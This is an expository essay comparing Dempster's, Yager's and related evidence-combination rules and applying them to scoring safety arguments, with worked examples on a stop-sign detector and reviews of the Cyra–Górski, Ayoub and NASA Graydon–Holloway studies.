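Yager's rule doesn't protect against double counting either. Two reports at 0.9 that share the same possible fault still combine to 0.99. A mathematical reviewer of *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* complained that the paper neglects statistical independence. The complaint was partly about another proposal in the paper, a scheme for combining information about an expert's competence and truthfulness. The reviewer noted that a truly competent expert has little reason to lie, so competence and truthfulness are hardly independent.

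When the sources conflict completely (K = 1), Dempster's rule gives no result, while Yager's rule puts all the mass on the whole frame. Sentz and Ferson show this with two sources that estimate the same quantity. All of one source's intervals lie between 1 and 5, and all of the other's lie between 6 and 14. Yager's rule does return an answer, but it is the entire number line, which is useless for estimating the quantity.

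Unlike Dempster's rule, Yager's rule also lets uncertain contrary evidence lower the belief from a source that is certain. Combining (1, 0, 0) with (0, 0.6, 0.4) gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). Belief falls from 1 to 0.4, but disbelief stays at zero because the first source assigns nothing to disbelief or uncertainty.

### A safety claim with a threshold

For a claim that either holds or fails, Yager's rule becomes:

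- b = b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂
- d = d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂
- u = u₁u₂ + b₁d₂ + d₁b₂

Suppose a stronger set of tests on the stop-sign detector justifies (0.9, 0, 0.1), while some weaker field reports about missed signs justify (0, 0.6, 0.4). The products are:

| | Field: fails (0.6) | Field: either (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Test: holds (0.9) | conflict, 0.54 | holds, 0.36 |
| Test: either (0.1) | fails, 0.06 | either, 0.04 |

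Dempster's rule divides the last three products by 0.46, and Yager's rule adds the 0.54 to the 0.04:

| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Yager | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

If the developers need a belief of at least 0.7 to accept the claim, the detector passes under Dempster's rule and fails under Yager's. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the choice of rule.

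Yager's rule gives lower disbelief than Dempster's as well as lower belief, so it is not always the more cautious choice. If the acceptance criterion were instead that disbelief must stay below 0.1, the detector would pass under Yager's rule, at 0.06, and fail under Dempster's, at 0.13. A safety engineer who wants to err towards pessimism has to set the threshold on belief, because under Yager's rule a limit on disbelief becomes easier to meet as the conflict grows.

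Of the uncertainty of 0.58, 0.54 comes from two sources that contradict each other, and only 0.04 from what both left open. Readers could also easily misread this figure, because u in a safety case normally stands for missing evidence, and the usual remedy is to collect more. More tests of the same kind wouldn't explain why the detector misses signs on the road. An engineer who uses Yager's rule should probably report K next to the triple, so that readers can tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart.

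The discounted reports from earlier, (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) and (0.10, 0.70, 0.20), give (0.49, 0.41, 0.10) under Dempster's rule and about (0.24, 0.20, 0.56) under Yager's. Neither belief reaches 0.7 under either rule, so the choice of rule doesn't affect acceptance here. The question looks less settled under Yager's rule, which leaves about 0.56 of the mass uncommitted, compared with 0.10 under Dempster's.

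In an extreme case, one source gives (0.99, 0.01, 0) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99, 0). The products for "holds" and "fails" are both 0.0099, and K is 0.9802. Dempster's rule rescales this to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the triple for a coin that has been tossed ten thousand times. Yager's rule gives about (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which is close to the triple for a coin that has never been tossed. Yager's result seems better, since the two sources together have established nothing. It isn't quite right, though, because two strong reports that contradict each other are a reason to investigate, unlike an absence of reports.

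There is also a continuous range of rules in between. Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed a family in 1991, which Sentz and Ferson describe, with a parameter k that controls how much of the conflict goes to the specific answers. For every subset except the whole frame,

m(A) = (1 + kK) q(A),

and the whole frame gets what remains. Setting k to 0 gives Yager's rule, and setting it to 1/(1 − K) gives Dempster's. In the stop-sign example, k can run from 0 to about 2.17 between the two rules, and the belief rises steadily from 0.36 to 0.78. It reaches the threshold of 0.7 at about k = 1.75. Inagaki applied the family to safety-control policies, but Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified way to choose k. Without one, a developer could pick whatever value gets the claim accepted.

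### The order of the reports

Yager's rule is commutative, so two sources give the same result in either order. But *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) lists it as not associative, so the result for three or more sources can depend on how they are grouped.

Take two favourable reports, A and C, both (0.9, 0, 0.1), and one unfavourable report, B, of (0, 0.9, 0.1). The engineer applies Yager's rule to two reports and then merges the result with the remaining one:

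| Grouping | After two reports | After all three |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, then C | (0.09, 0.09, 0.82) | (0.828, 0.009, 0.163) |
| A with C, then B | (0.99, 0, 0.01) | (0.099, 0.009, 0.892) |

The belief is 0.828 in the top row and 0.099 in the bottom row. In the top row, the conflict between A and B becomes ignorance before C is added. Ignorance doesn't conflict with C, so most of it becomes support for C's conclusion, and B's contrary evidence is nearly lost. In the bottom row, B is added last and conflicts with almost all the evidence before it. With a threshold of 0.7, whether the detector is acceptable could depend on the date someone files a report.

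Yager's remedy is to delay the step that turns conflict into ignorance. *Quasi-Associative Operations in the Combination of Evidence* (Yager, 1987) defines a class of operations that covers both averaging and the combination of belief functions. For example, the average of 2 and 4 is 3, and the average of 3 and 9 is 6, but the average of all three original numbers is 5. The stored 3 is not enough to find the correct average once the 9 arrives, but someone who has stored the sum, 6, and the count, 2, can add the 9 and divide 15 by 3. Averaging is *quasi-associative* because it is built from associative operations (adding and counting) but is not itself associative.

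For Yager's rule, the quantities to store are the unnormalised products, with the conflict in a separate account. After reports A and B, the engineer has 0.09 for "holds", 0.09 for "fails", 0.01 for "either" and 0.81 for conflict. Report C then changes them as follows:

- Holds: 0.09 × (0.9 + 0.1) + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099
- Fails: 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009
- Either: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Conflict: 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.891

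The engineer moves the conflict to "either" only at this point, which gives (0.099, 0.009, 0.892). Combining the evidence in any other order gives the same triple. However, the engineer has to keep four numbers instead of three for every claim. If a tool stores only the finished triple, or a team merges some of the evidence in one document and the rest in another, the result depends on the order again.

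Dempster's rule gives about (0.91, 0.08, 0.01) for the same three reports, in any order. The 0.91 is much higher than the 0.099 from Yager's rule, and it is far from obvious that the lower figure is better, since two fairly reliable sources support the claim and one equally reliable source opposes it.

### Diluted agreement and lasting ignorance

Yager's rule can weaken a claim that every source favours. For the two experts who each reported the same 90% base rate, (0.9, 0.1, 0), it gives (0.81, 0.01, 0.18). This understates the belief, which Dempster's rule overstated at about 0.99. The 0.18 of uncertainty comes from pairing each expert's belief with the other's disbelief, even though their reports are identical.

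More sources make this worse. Suppose the engineers have several independent test reports on the detector, all equal to the discounted report of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), and combine them properly, moving the conflict only at the end:

| Number of reports | Belief under Yager's rule | Uncertainty under Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Under Yager's rule, one report is enough to meet a threshold of 0.7, but ten identical reports fall short because each contains a little disbelief, which conflicts with the belief in the others. Each new report adds to this conflict. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* describes the general problem: K may tend to 1 as the number of sources grows, so a K close to 1 no longer shows whether the sources seriously disagree or there are just many of them. Dempster's rule has the same K, but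 dividing by 1 − K removes the conflict from the combined result.

A single strong objection also limits the belief. If the engineer combines all the sources before moving the conflict, the combined belief can't exceed 1 − d, where d is the disbelief from any one source. Report B in the earlier example has a disbelief of 0.9, so the belief stays below 0.1 even if a hundred favourable reports follow. Under Dempster's rule, combining B with three favourable reports brings the belief to 0.99.

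This limit has some merit for safety. Successful tests shouldn't outweigh a credible report that the detector misses stop signs until someone has explained the report. If the developers then fix the fault, the report describes an older version of the detector and no longer belongs in the calculation. But the formula can't decide to remove it, and if an engineer leaves it in, the belief will never recover.

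Sentz and Ferson defend Yager's rule as an "epistemologically honest interpretation of the evidence", because it doesn't alter the evidence by normalising the conflict away. That description is fair for the tumour, whose small product stays small, but less so for meningitis, which gets a belief of zero even though one doctor was 99% sure of it. The rule assigns almost all of the combined mass to ignorance, although neither doctor was ignorant. It also discards the fairly useful information that the illness is probably either meningitis or a concussion.

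The probabilistic reading of Dempster's rule raises a deeper objection. When the two spies contradict each other, they can't both be reliable. Conditional probability therefore removes the 0.72 assigned to that combination, while Yager's rule keeps it and labels it ignorance. Trust in the first spy's message then falls from 0.9 to 0.18 under Yager's rule, compared with 0.64 under Dempster's. Anyone who accepts the original reliabilities and the independence of the sources has no reason to accept 0.18.

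The best reply is that conflict should reduce confidence in those assumptions, and more surprising conflict should reduce it further. For the two doctors, Dempster's rule relies on an event with a probability of only 0.0001. For the tests at 0.9 and the field reports at 0.6, the corresponding event has a probability of 0.46, so the conflict is hardly surprising. Yager's rule seems well suited to the doctors, but it is harder to justify in the stop-sign example unless the engineer has separate reasons to doubt the numbers. The rule moves all of K to ignorance in both cases, regardless of how surprising the conflict is.

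### Three alternatives

*The intersection probability* (2022) describes Smets's unnormalised rule, which leaves the conflict on the empty set instead of normalising it away or moving it to other subsets. For the stop-sign claim, the rule gives 0.36 for "holds", 0.06 for "fails", 0.04 for "either" and 0.54 for the empty set. These are the four numbers that the engineer must store under Yager's remedy, so Smets's rule is associative.

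The 0.54 could indicate a missing answer if a patient had a fourth illness, but a well-defined safety claim either holds or fails, so here it can only be a warning. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* objects that the rule only postpones the problem, because Smets's method of converting masses into probabilities still divides by 1 − K. In the example, the resulting probability that the claim holds is 0.83, the same as after Dempster's rule, whereas after Yager's rule it would be 0.65.

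Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a more selective rule. It assumes that both sources are right when they are compatible, and that at least one is right when they conflict. If one source supports B and the other supports C, and these have no answer in common, the product goes to "B or C". For the two doctors, this produces:

| Subset | Mass |
|---|---|
| Meningitis or concussion | 0.9801 |
| Meningitis or tumour | 0.0099 |
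| Concussion or tumour | 0.0099 |
| Tumour | 0.0001 |

The plausibility of a tumour is now about 0.02, compared with 1 under Yager's rule, so the result preserves the doctors' shared view that a tumour is unlikely. On a frame with two answers, however, the two rules give the same result. The only possible conflict is between "holds" and "fails", and "holds or fails" is the whole frame, so both rules assign the conflicting mass there. *General combination rules* gives a numerical example in which the two rules return identical masses. A safety engineer who combines two triples therefore gains nothing by using Dubois and Prade's rule instead of Yager's.

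(The name can mislead. Sentz and Ferson, and also El-Mahassni, use it for a rule that takes the union of every pair of subsets, whether they conflict or not. That rule turns the stop-sign evidence into (0, 0, 1).)

Averaging involves no multiplication. The averages for the stop-sign claim are (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), and for the two doctors they are 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for a concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. An engineer can give more reliable sources a larger weight. Averaging is idempotent, so if one report is the only evidence, filing it twice changes nothing, and ten reports of (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) still give a belief of 0.72. But independent agreement doesn't strengthen the belief, so two unrelated tests at 0.9 still average 0.9. The average also hides conflict, because a reader who sees (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) can't tell whether two sources disagreed or both reported those values.

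Of the rules compared here on the stop-sign claim, only Dempster's brings the belief above 0.7.

### Choosing between the rules

El-Mahassni offers a series of questions for choosing a rule. If the true answer may lie outside the frame, he recommends Smets's rule. If the frame is complete but at least one source is unreliable, he recommends taking unions. If the sources are reliable but partly contradict each other, he recommends Yager's rule. This leaves Dempster's rule for cases without conflict, where Yager's rule gives the same result.

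This is a strange use of Yager's rule, because the analyst reaches it only after declaring every source reliable. If the sources are reliable and independent, conditional probability supports Dempster's rule. Yager's rule, which moves the conflict to ignorance, makes more sense when the analyst suspects that some source is unreliable and can't tell which.

Sentz and Ferson ask instead whether the conflict is relevant. They imagine using two sensors whose ranges barely overlap to decide which target has the highest priority. Most of the conflict arises because each sensor detects targets that the other cannot, and is irrelevant to the decision, so they think Dempster's rule may be appropriate even though K is high. As the relevant conflict grows, they lean towards Yager's rule. If the resulting ignorance is high, they suggest asking whether to combine the evidence at all. For the stop-sign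 detector, that would mean checking whether the tests and the field reports cover the same roads, weather and software version before merging them into one triple.

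## Two early methods for scoring safety arguments

Before safety cases for machine learning became common, two research groups developed methods for scoring a whole safety argument with belief functions. In both methods, reviewers rate the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and formulas combine the ratings step by step into a score for the top claim. The formula for each step depends on how the items below a claim support it, so reviewers must decide whether two items address the same question before combining them. If they do, one method uses Yager's rule and the other uses Dempster's.

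### Arguments rated in words

*Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes the older method, Visual Assessment of Arguments, which comes from Gdańsk University of Technology. The method follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described an argument as a claim, the data behind it and a *warrant* that explains why the data support the claim. Toulmin's model also has a qualifier, which records how strongly the claim follows, and a rebuttal, which gives reasons against the claim.

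Górski, Cyra and colleagues adapted this model for engineers in *Representing and appraising Toulmin model arguments in trust cases* (2008). They divide the data into facts that point to evidence, assumptions that need no further argument, and narrower claims with arguments of their own. Rebuttals become counter-arguments. They omit the qualifier because the calculated rating already shows how certain the claim is. The explicit warrant is useful because reviewers can rate it, whereas a GSN diagram may show only an arrow.

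Reviewers rate each fact, each assumption and each warrant that has no argument of its own. They use two scales, which Cyra and Górski first spaced evenly between 0 and 1:

- **Decision:** rejectable (0), opposable (1/3), tolerable (2/3), acceptable (1).
- **Confidence:** lack of confidence (0), very low (0.2), low (0.4), high (0.6), very high (0.8), for sure (1).

Writing Dec and Conf for the two numbers, the conversion to belief, disbelief and uncertainty is

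b = Conf × Dec, d = Conf × (1 − Dec), u = 1 − Conf.

The decision records the balance of the evidence, and the confidence records its weight. The main example is PIPS, a system that provided personalised health services. Suppose there is good evidence that its devices satisfy the European Medical Devices Directive, but they have not yet been formally certified. Cyra and Górski rate this "with very high confidence acceptable", which gives (0.8, 0, 0.2). If the devices met most of the requirements but failed an important one, and the evidence were substantial but incomplete, the rating would be "with high confidence opposable", or (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). With no confidence, every decision gives (0, 0, 1).

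Experts find words easier to use than decimals, although the words still stand for decimals. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) also builds a newer method on phrases such as "very high belief", and still lists subjectivity and precision among the problems of quantitative methods.

### A formula for each type of step

Cyra and Górski distinguish four types of step, and PIPS has an example of each:

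- **Complementary.** Information reaches the system through devices, questionnaires and product codes. If one channel is unreliable, the claim that the information is valid becomes weaker but does not collapse.
- **Necessary and sufficient.** Device readings are reliable if the devices and the data transmission are both reliable. If either fails, so does the claim.
- **Sufficient.** If the devices conform to the directive, and conformity implies valid readings, the readings are valid. If the devices don't conform, nothing follows about the readings.
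- **Alternative.** The last two arguments both support the same claim about the readings, and each could stand alone.

In the formulas below, w is the belief in the warrant, and the uncertainty is whatever remains.

| Type of step | Belief | Disbelief | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂ | d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂ | Yager's rule |
| Complementary | w × weighted mean of the beliefs | w × weighted mean of the disbeliefs | Weighted average |
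| Necessary and sufficient | w × product of the beliefs | w × (1 − product of the plausibilities) | Product |
| Sufficient | w × product of the beliefs | 0 | Product |

Only the alternative step uses Yager's rule, and no step uses Dempster's rule with its normalisation. The choice wouldn't matter for a necessary and sufficient step, because evidence about the devices cannot contradict evidence about the transmission. K is therefore 0, and both rules would give the same products. In the three types with a warrant, w acts as the reliability α in discounting. This is sensible, because a bad inference is not evidence against its conclusion.

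In one of their examples of a necessary and sufficient step, the warrant is certain, one premise is "with low confidence rejectable", (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the other is "with low confidence acceptable", (0.4, 0, 0.6). The conclusion's belief is 0 × 0.4 = 0 and its disbelief is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, so it is also "with low confidence rejectable". If both premises were "with low confidence rejectable", the disbelief would rise to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is closest to "with high confidence rejectable".

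In the stop-sign detector example, G2 is the claim that the detector gets good results on the test images, and G3 is the claim that those images are adequate for UK roads. The step from G2 and G3 to G1 is a sufficient one, since poor images wouldn't show that the detector fails. If a reviewer rates both goals "with very high confidence acceptable" and is sure of the warrant, the belief in G1 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the triple is (0.64, 0, 0.36).

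Now add a counter-argument from the field reports, which the reviewer rates "with high confidence acceptable". The method swaps belief and disbelief in a counter-argument, so this one becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4). It then merges the two lines of argument:

| Rule | Result for G1 | Nearest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yager's, as in the method | (0.26, 0.22, 0.53) | With low confidence tolerable |
| Dempster's, for comparison | (0.42, 0.35, 0.23) | With very high confidence tolerable |

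Cyra and Górski want confidence to fall when two arguments contradict each other, which seems a good reason to prefer Yager's rule here. Dempster's rule gives a higher confidence than either argument had alone.

They overstate the effect, though, when they write that two opposing arguments with equal confidence leave a "lack of confidence". With evenly spaced scales and "high" confidence on both sides, Yager's rule gives (0.24, 0.24, 0.52). The confidence is 0.48, which is closest to "low". It is zero only when both arguments have full confidence or neither has any.

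The paper gives the formula for two arguments and calls for "appropriate modifications" when there are more. It doesn't specify the order in which a tool should merge them, and the order can change the result under Yager's rule. This problem may rarely have come up in practice, because Górski and colleagues report that they seldom used counter-arguments in their own cases, and the two rules agree when there is no contrary evidence.

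### Calibrating the scales on students

"Very high" confidence may not correspond to 0.8, so Cyra and Górski ran an experiment to find better numbers. For each rule, they fitted a scaling function that raises or lowers the values of the four intermediate confidence levels and the two intermediate decisions. A tool applies the function to the ratings, runs the formula, and then reverses the function to convert the result back into words.

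The participants were 31 Master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on the subject. Cyra and Górski split them into three groups, one each for the alternative, complementary, and necessary-and-sufficient rules. They left out the sufficient rule because it resembles the necessary-and-sufficient rule. Each student received five small arguments, each with ten random sets of ratings for its premises, and rated the conclusion for every set, which produced 50 answers per student. Each student then answered ten of the questions again.

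Cyra and Górski excluded students who cheated or whose answers were incomplete or made no sense, which left 24 questionnaires. They calculated two root-mean-square errors, using the distance between neighbouring levels on a scale as the unit. *Consistency* compares a student's first and repeated answers, and *accuracy* compares the students' answers with the formula.

| Rule | Questionnaires | Consistency: confidence | Consistency: decision | Accuracy: confidence | Accuracy: decision |
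|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Necessary and sufficient | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The consistency errors range from 0.62 to 1.03 categories, and the accuracy errors from 0.66 to 1.10. So the formulas' results typically differ from a student's answer by up to about one category, such as "high" instead of "very high", and the students' answers differ from their own earlier ones by nearly as much.

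Cyra and Górski conclude that no formula could have done better on these data. This isn't quite right. If each answer is a student's settled opinion plus a random error, the difference between two answers contains two errors, while a formula that matched the settled opinion would miss by only one. Its error would be about 0.7 times the consistency figure, or 0.73 instead of 1.06 for confidence under the alternative rule. (Students also disagree with one another, and no single formula can match them all.)

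Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, raise a more serious objection. The same answers were used to set the scaling functions and to test them, so the accuracy figures may be too high. Holding back part of the data for the test would have avoided this. Each rule has only six adjustable numbers, fitted to 300 to 500 answers, so the distortion is probably small for these students and arguments. The narrow sample is a bigger worry, because each rule was tested on five arguments rated by at most ten people. Experienced safety assessors might answer differently.

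Even a perfect match would show only that the formula reproduces students' opinions, which could be wrong. The experiment also tested only single steps, and nobody checked whether errors grow as the formulas combine ratings over many steps. This matters because the case for the method is that people judge small steps reasonably well but struggle with large arguments. Cyra and Górski also didn't report how well Dempster's rule would have matched the answers of the eight students in the alternative group, so the experiment doesn't directly support choosing Yager's rule.

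The calibration raises the result of one complementary step about PIPS by one level. On the evenly spaced scales, the premises average (0.68, 0.10, 0.22) and the belief in the warrant is 0.4. This gives about (0.27, 0.04, 0.69), or "with low confidence acceptable", while the published result is "with high confidence acceptable". The fitted constants are not in the paper, so Graydon and Holloway could reproduce the example only with the software that Górski's group supplied.

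### Sufficient or insufficient

The other method was developed at the University of Pennsylvania while the US Food and Drug Administration was preparing to ask for safety cases for certain medical devices. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013) uses the frame {Sufficient, Insufficient}. For each item of evidence, a reviewer gives one number for how far it seems sufficient to support its goal and another for how far it seems insufficient, and the rest is uncertainty. The reviewer bases these numbers on the confidence argument or on some other measure of confidence.

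Asking for both numbers is meant to counter confirmation bias, because reviewers have to look for reasons to reject the evidence as well as to accept it. Ayoub and colleagues report that their preliminary experience was encouraging, but they didn't run an experiment.

The new frame has its own problem, because evidence can be insufficient for a claim without counting against it. A test of the stop-sign detector on ten images is insufficient, but as evidence about the detector it is close to (0, 0, 1). A reviewer who takes "insufficient" literally might rate it (0, 0.9, 0.1). Combining this with a good test at (0.9, 0, 0.1) by Dempster's rule gives about (0.47, 0.47, 0.05), so a nearly uninformative test would roughly halve the support from a good one. To avoid this, reviewers have to treat "insufficient" as if it meant "contrary".

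The choice of formula again depends on the type of argument, and here it depends on how much of the claim each item covers. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has to satisfy ten safety requirements. Some of the support comes from formal verification, which is mathematical proof, and some from testing. Suppose verification deserves (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and testing (0.5, 0.2, 0.3):

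| Type | Verified | Tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 1–10 | 1–10 | Dempster's rule | (0.81, 0.11, 0.07) |
| Disjoint | 1–3 | 4–10 | Average, weighted 3 to 7 | (0.56, 0.17, 0.27) |
| Overlap | 1–4 | 4–10 | Dempster's rule for requirement 4, then a weighted average | (0.59, 0.16, 0.25) |
| Containment | 1–4 | 1–10 | Dempster's rule for 1–4, then a weighted average | (0.63, 0.16, 0.21) |

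Ayoub and colleagues apply Dempster's rule only where two items of evidence cover the same part of a claim, and they join the parts with a weighted average. Splitting the evidence this way assumes that it deserves the same rating for each requirement as for all of them together. They also describe an "arbitrary" type, where some items overlap but no part of the claim has support from all of them. Sentz and Ferson use the same term for sources that have no single answer in common. Ayoub and colleagues leave this type for future work, because averaging before applying Dempster's rule gives a different result from averaging afterwards.

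The type is a matter of judgement, and it can decide whether a claim meets a threshold. With these two ratings, sufficiency ranges from 0.56 to 0.81 depending on the type, so a claim could fall on either side of a threshold of 0.7. In one of their examples, two goals each seem to support the whole claim that some hardware has no systematic flaw, but one goal relies on tests and assumes that they reveal all wiring and configuration errors. A reviewer who thinks the tests reveal only 80% of the flaws would change the type from alternative to containment. If the testing goal is rated 0.7 and the other 0.5, this change would lower sufficiency from 0.81 to 0.75.

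An average may not suit the disjoint type. If a system must satisfy all ten requirements, failing one makes the claim false. Under Cyra and Górski's method, this would probably be a necessary and sufficient step. If the warrant were certain, the same evidence would then give (0.35, 0.28, 0.37) instead of (0.56, 0.17, 0.27).

Ayoub and colleagues knew of this type and rejected it. They believe that every premise in a safety case should contribute something, so that no single premise can defeat the argument. They add that if one premise could, a reviewer should simply check it without any calculation. This might work for one critical premise, but in an argument that covers every hazard in turn, nearly every premise is critical. Graydon and Holloway later built counterexamples to both methods, some of which rely on the way averaging hides a weak premise and multiplying magnifies small doubts.

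### A worked example with a missing hazard

Ayoub and colleagues also treat each unsupported part of a claim as a missing item with the triple (0, 0, 1) and average it in, weighted by its share of the claim. If the evidence covers a share s, this multiplies sufficiency and insufficiency by s and moves the remainder to uncertainty, which is the discounting formula with s in place of α. Reviewers should look for three kinds of gap: a part of the claim that nothing lower in the argument addresses, a weakness in the inference, and a faulty context or justification.

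In their main example, the top goal, G1, states that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. The context lists three hazards. Goal G2 states that the first has been eliminated, and formal verification supports this goal at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Goal G3 states that the probability of the second is below one in a million. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures combine to cause a hazard, supports this goal at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and testing supports it at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The argument does not address the third hazard.

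The fault tree and the tests both cover the whole of G3, so Dempster's rule applies. The conflict is K = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The remaining products sum to 0.66 for "sufficient", 0.09 for "insufficient" and 0.06 for "either", and dividing these by 1 − K = 0.81 gives the second row below.

| Step | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2, from formal verification | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
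| G3, by Dempster's rule | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| G3, × 0.8 because the one-in-a-million limit is justified for only 80% of cases | 0.652 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Average of G2 and G3 | 0.726 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| × 2/3 for the hazard that nothing addresses | 0.484 | 0.063 | 0.453 |
| G1, × 0.7 and × 1/2 | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.809 |

The 0.7 in the last row reflects a 30% chance that hazards occur in combination, a possibility the argument does not address. The 1/2 reflects a reviewer's belief that the analysis identified only three of six hazards. Ayoub and colleagues expect most reviewers to reject this argument because its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. They add that the calculation helps to find the argument's weaknesses, starting with the unaddressed hazard.

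Using Yager's rule at G3 would change the sufficiency of G1 from 0.169 to 0.155. The choice of rule matters little here because the corrections for missing support are much larger. These corrections are guesses about what the argument leaves out. A reviewer who was sure that six hazards existed could presumably name the three that the argument omits. Ayoub and colleagues admit that reviewers will often be uncertain about such numbers and leave that problem for later work.

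The factor of 2/3 is also too high. If an argument gives no support for the claim that one of three hazards is under control, it does not support the claim that all three are. Cyra and Górski's product would make the belief zero in that case.

### Zadeh's problem with two answers

Ayoub and colleagues mention Zadeh's objection to normalisation and say they avoid the problem because the elements of their sets "are not independent". They may mean that "either" overlaps with both "sufficient" and "insufficient". But the doctors' frame also has overlapping subsets, such as "meningitis or tumour". The doctors put no mass on those subsets, and a reviewer could likewise put no mass on "either".

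They are right that the most startling part of the example, where an answer both sources consider unlikely becomes certain, can't happen with only two answers. If two reviewers each give more mass to "sufficient" than to "insufficient", the combined result does too, because each product in the formula for b is at least as large as its counterpart in the formula for d.

The normalisation still removes the conflict. In the worked example, Yager's rule would leave G3 with an uncertainty of 0.25, of which 0.19 is conflict. Dempster's rule reduces the uncertainty to 0.074, which is lower than that of either the fault tree (0.2) or the tests (0.3).

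When Dempster's rule combines any two sources on a two-answer frame, the result is never more uncertain than either source alone, however badly they disagree. The conflict K can't exceed b₂ + d₂, which equals 1 − u₂, so 1 − K is at least u₂. The combined uncertainty, u₁u₂ / (1 − K), is therefore at most u₁, and by the same reasoning at most u₂.

Graydon and Holloway supply a harder test. They add a third item to G3, an operating history in which the hazard has occurred far more often than the limit allows, and rate it (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Combining all three items gives:

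| Rule for G3 | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0.326 | 0.660 | 0.014 |
| Yager's, moving the conflict at the end | 0.069 | 0.140 | 0.792 |

The three items contradict each other on 0.79 of the product mass, but Dempster's rule gives an uncertainty of 0.014. Ayoub and colleagues rejected their own example because its uncertainty was high, and that warning sign can't appear here. A reviewer who looks at G3 would still notice that insufficiency is twice as high as sufficiency. But the method then averages G3 with the other hazards, so a reviewer who reads only the triple for the top goal may never see the disagreement.

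## NASA's review of twelve confidence methods

Graydon and Holloway built the example with the bad operating history while testing twelve methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument. They got nine of the twelve to produce an implausible answer, including five of the six that use belief functions or something close to them. Yager's rule would have changed little in most of these five, because the problem usually arose at a step that used neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's.

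The review came out in 2016 at NASA's Langley Research Center. Graydon and Holloway published a journal version in *Safety Science* in 2017.

### How they tested the methods

The twelve methods come from fifteen papers, which Graydon and Holloway found through web searches, alerts and references. They tried to find as many proposals as possible rather than a representative sample. Five methods use Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram, and one uses a weighted average. The other six use belief functions, or triples of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, or Evidential Reasoning, a version of belief functions for decisions with many criteria.

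For each method, the reviewers recorded what its proponents claimed and what evidence they offered. The reviewers then recalculated the published example to check that they had understood the method, and altered the example to look for an implausible result. Where possible, they kept the proponents' own ratings, weights and formulas so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the method.

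All nine methods with a usable example failed. The other three could not be tested, because two lacked an example complete enough to recalculate and the third's example was too unclear to alter sensibly.

| Fault | Methods affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence masks missing or contrary evidence | 6 | Twenty well-controlled hazards hide one that keeps occurring |
| The result depends on how engineers divide up the hazards | 3 | Merging nineteen hazards into one changes the confidence |
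| A fault particular to one method | 3 | Two incompetent engineers earn a perfect score |

Some methods have more than one fault. The Bayesian networks did no better than the rest. In one network, Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

### A hazard that keeps occurring

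The main masking example extends the argument by Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that each of the first twenty has been eliminated, with a rating of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for each. The last is the hazard in goal G3, with the same fault tree, tests and bad operating history as before.

Dempster's rule leaves G3 with a sufficiency of 0.326. The method then averages all 21 hazards with equal weights, so the sufficiency of the top goal is

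(20 × 0.8 + 0.326) / 21 = 0.777.

Graydon and Holloway did not try Yager's rule. The last column is a new calculation from their ratings, moving the conflict to uncertainty after all the evidence about G3 is in:

| Evidence about G3 | Top goal, with Dempster's rule at G3 | Top goal, with Yager's rule at G3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree and tests | (0.801, 0.101, 0.099) | (0.793, 0.100, 0.107) |
| The same, plus the operating history | (0.777, 0.127, 0.096) | (0.765, 0.102, 0.133) |

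Ayoub and colleagues set no exact standard for accepting an argument, but if arguments are rejected only when uncertainty is high relative to sufficiency, this one passes in all four cells. Adding the unfavorable evidence slightly lowers the uncertainty under Dempster's rule and raises it to 0.133 under Yager's, which is still low compared with a sufficiency of 0.765.

No rule for merging the evidence about G3 could have prevented this. Even if G3 were certainly false, at (0, 1, 0), the average would still give the top goal a sufficiency of 0.762. The top goal states that *all* the hazards are under control, so one uncontrolled hazard makes it false, but that hazard has a weight of only 1/21 in the average.

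Two methods outside the belief-function family fail in the same way. One takes a weighted average of ratings from −2 to 2. If an engineer thinks one of ten hazards probably isn't under control, the overall rating drops only from 2 to 1.85. The other, a Bayesian network, averages confidence in an aircraft's airspeed probe with confidence in its software. When the probe is known to fail too often, confidence in the system drops only from high to medium.

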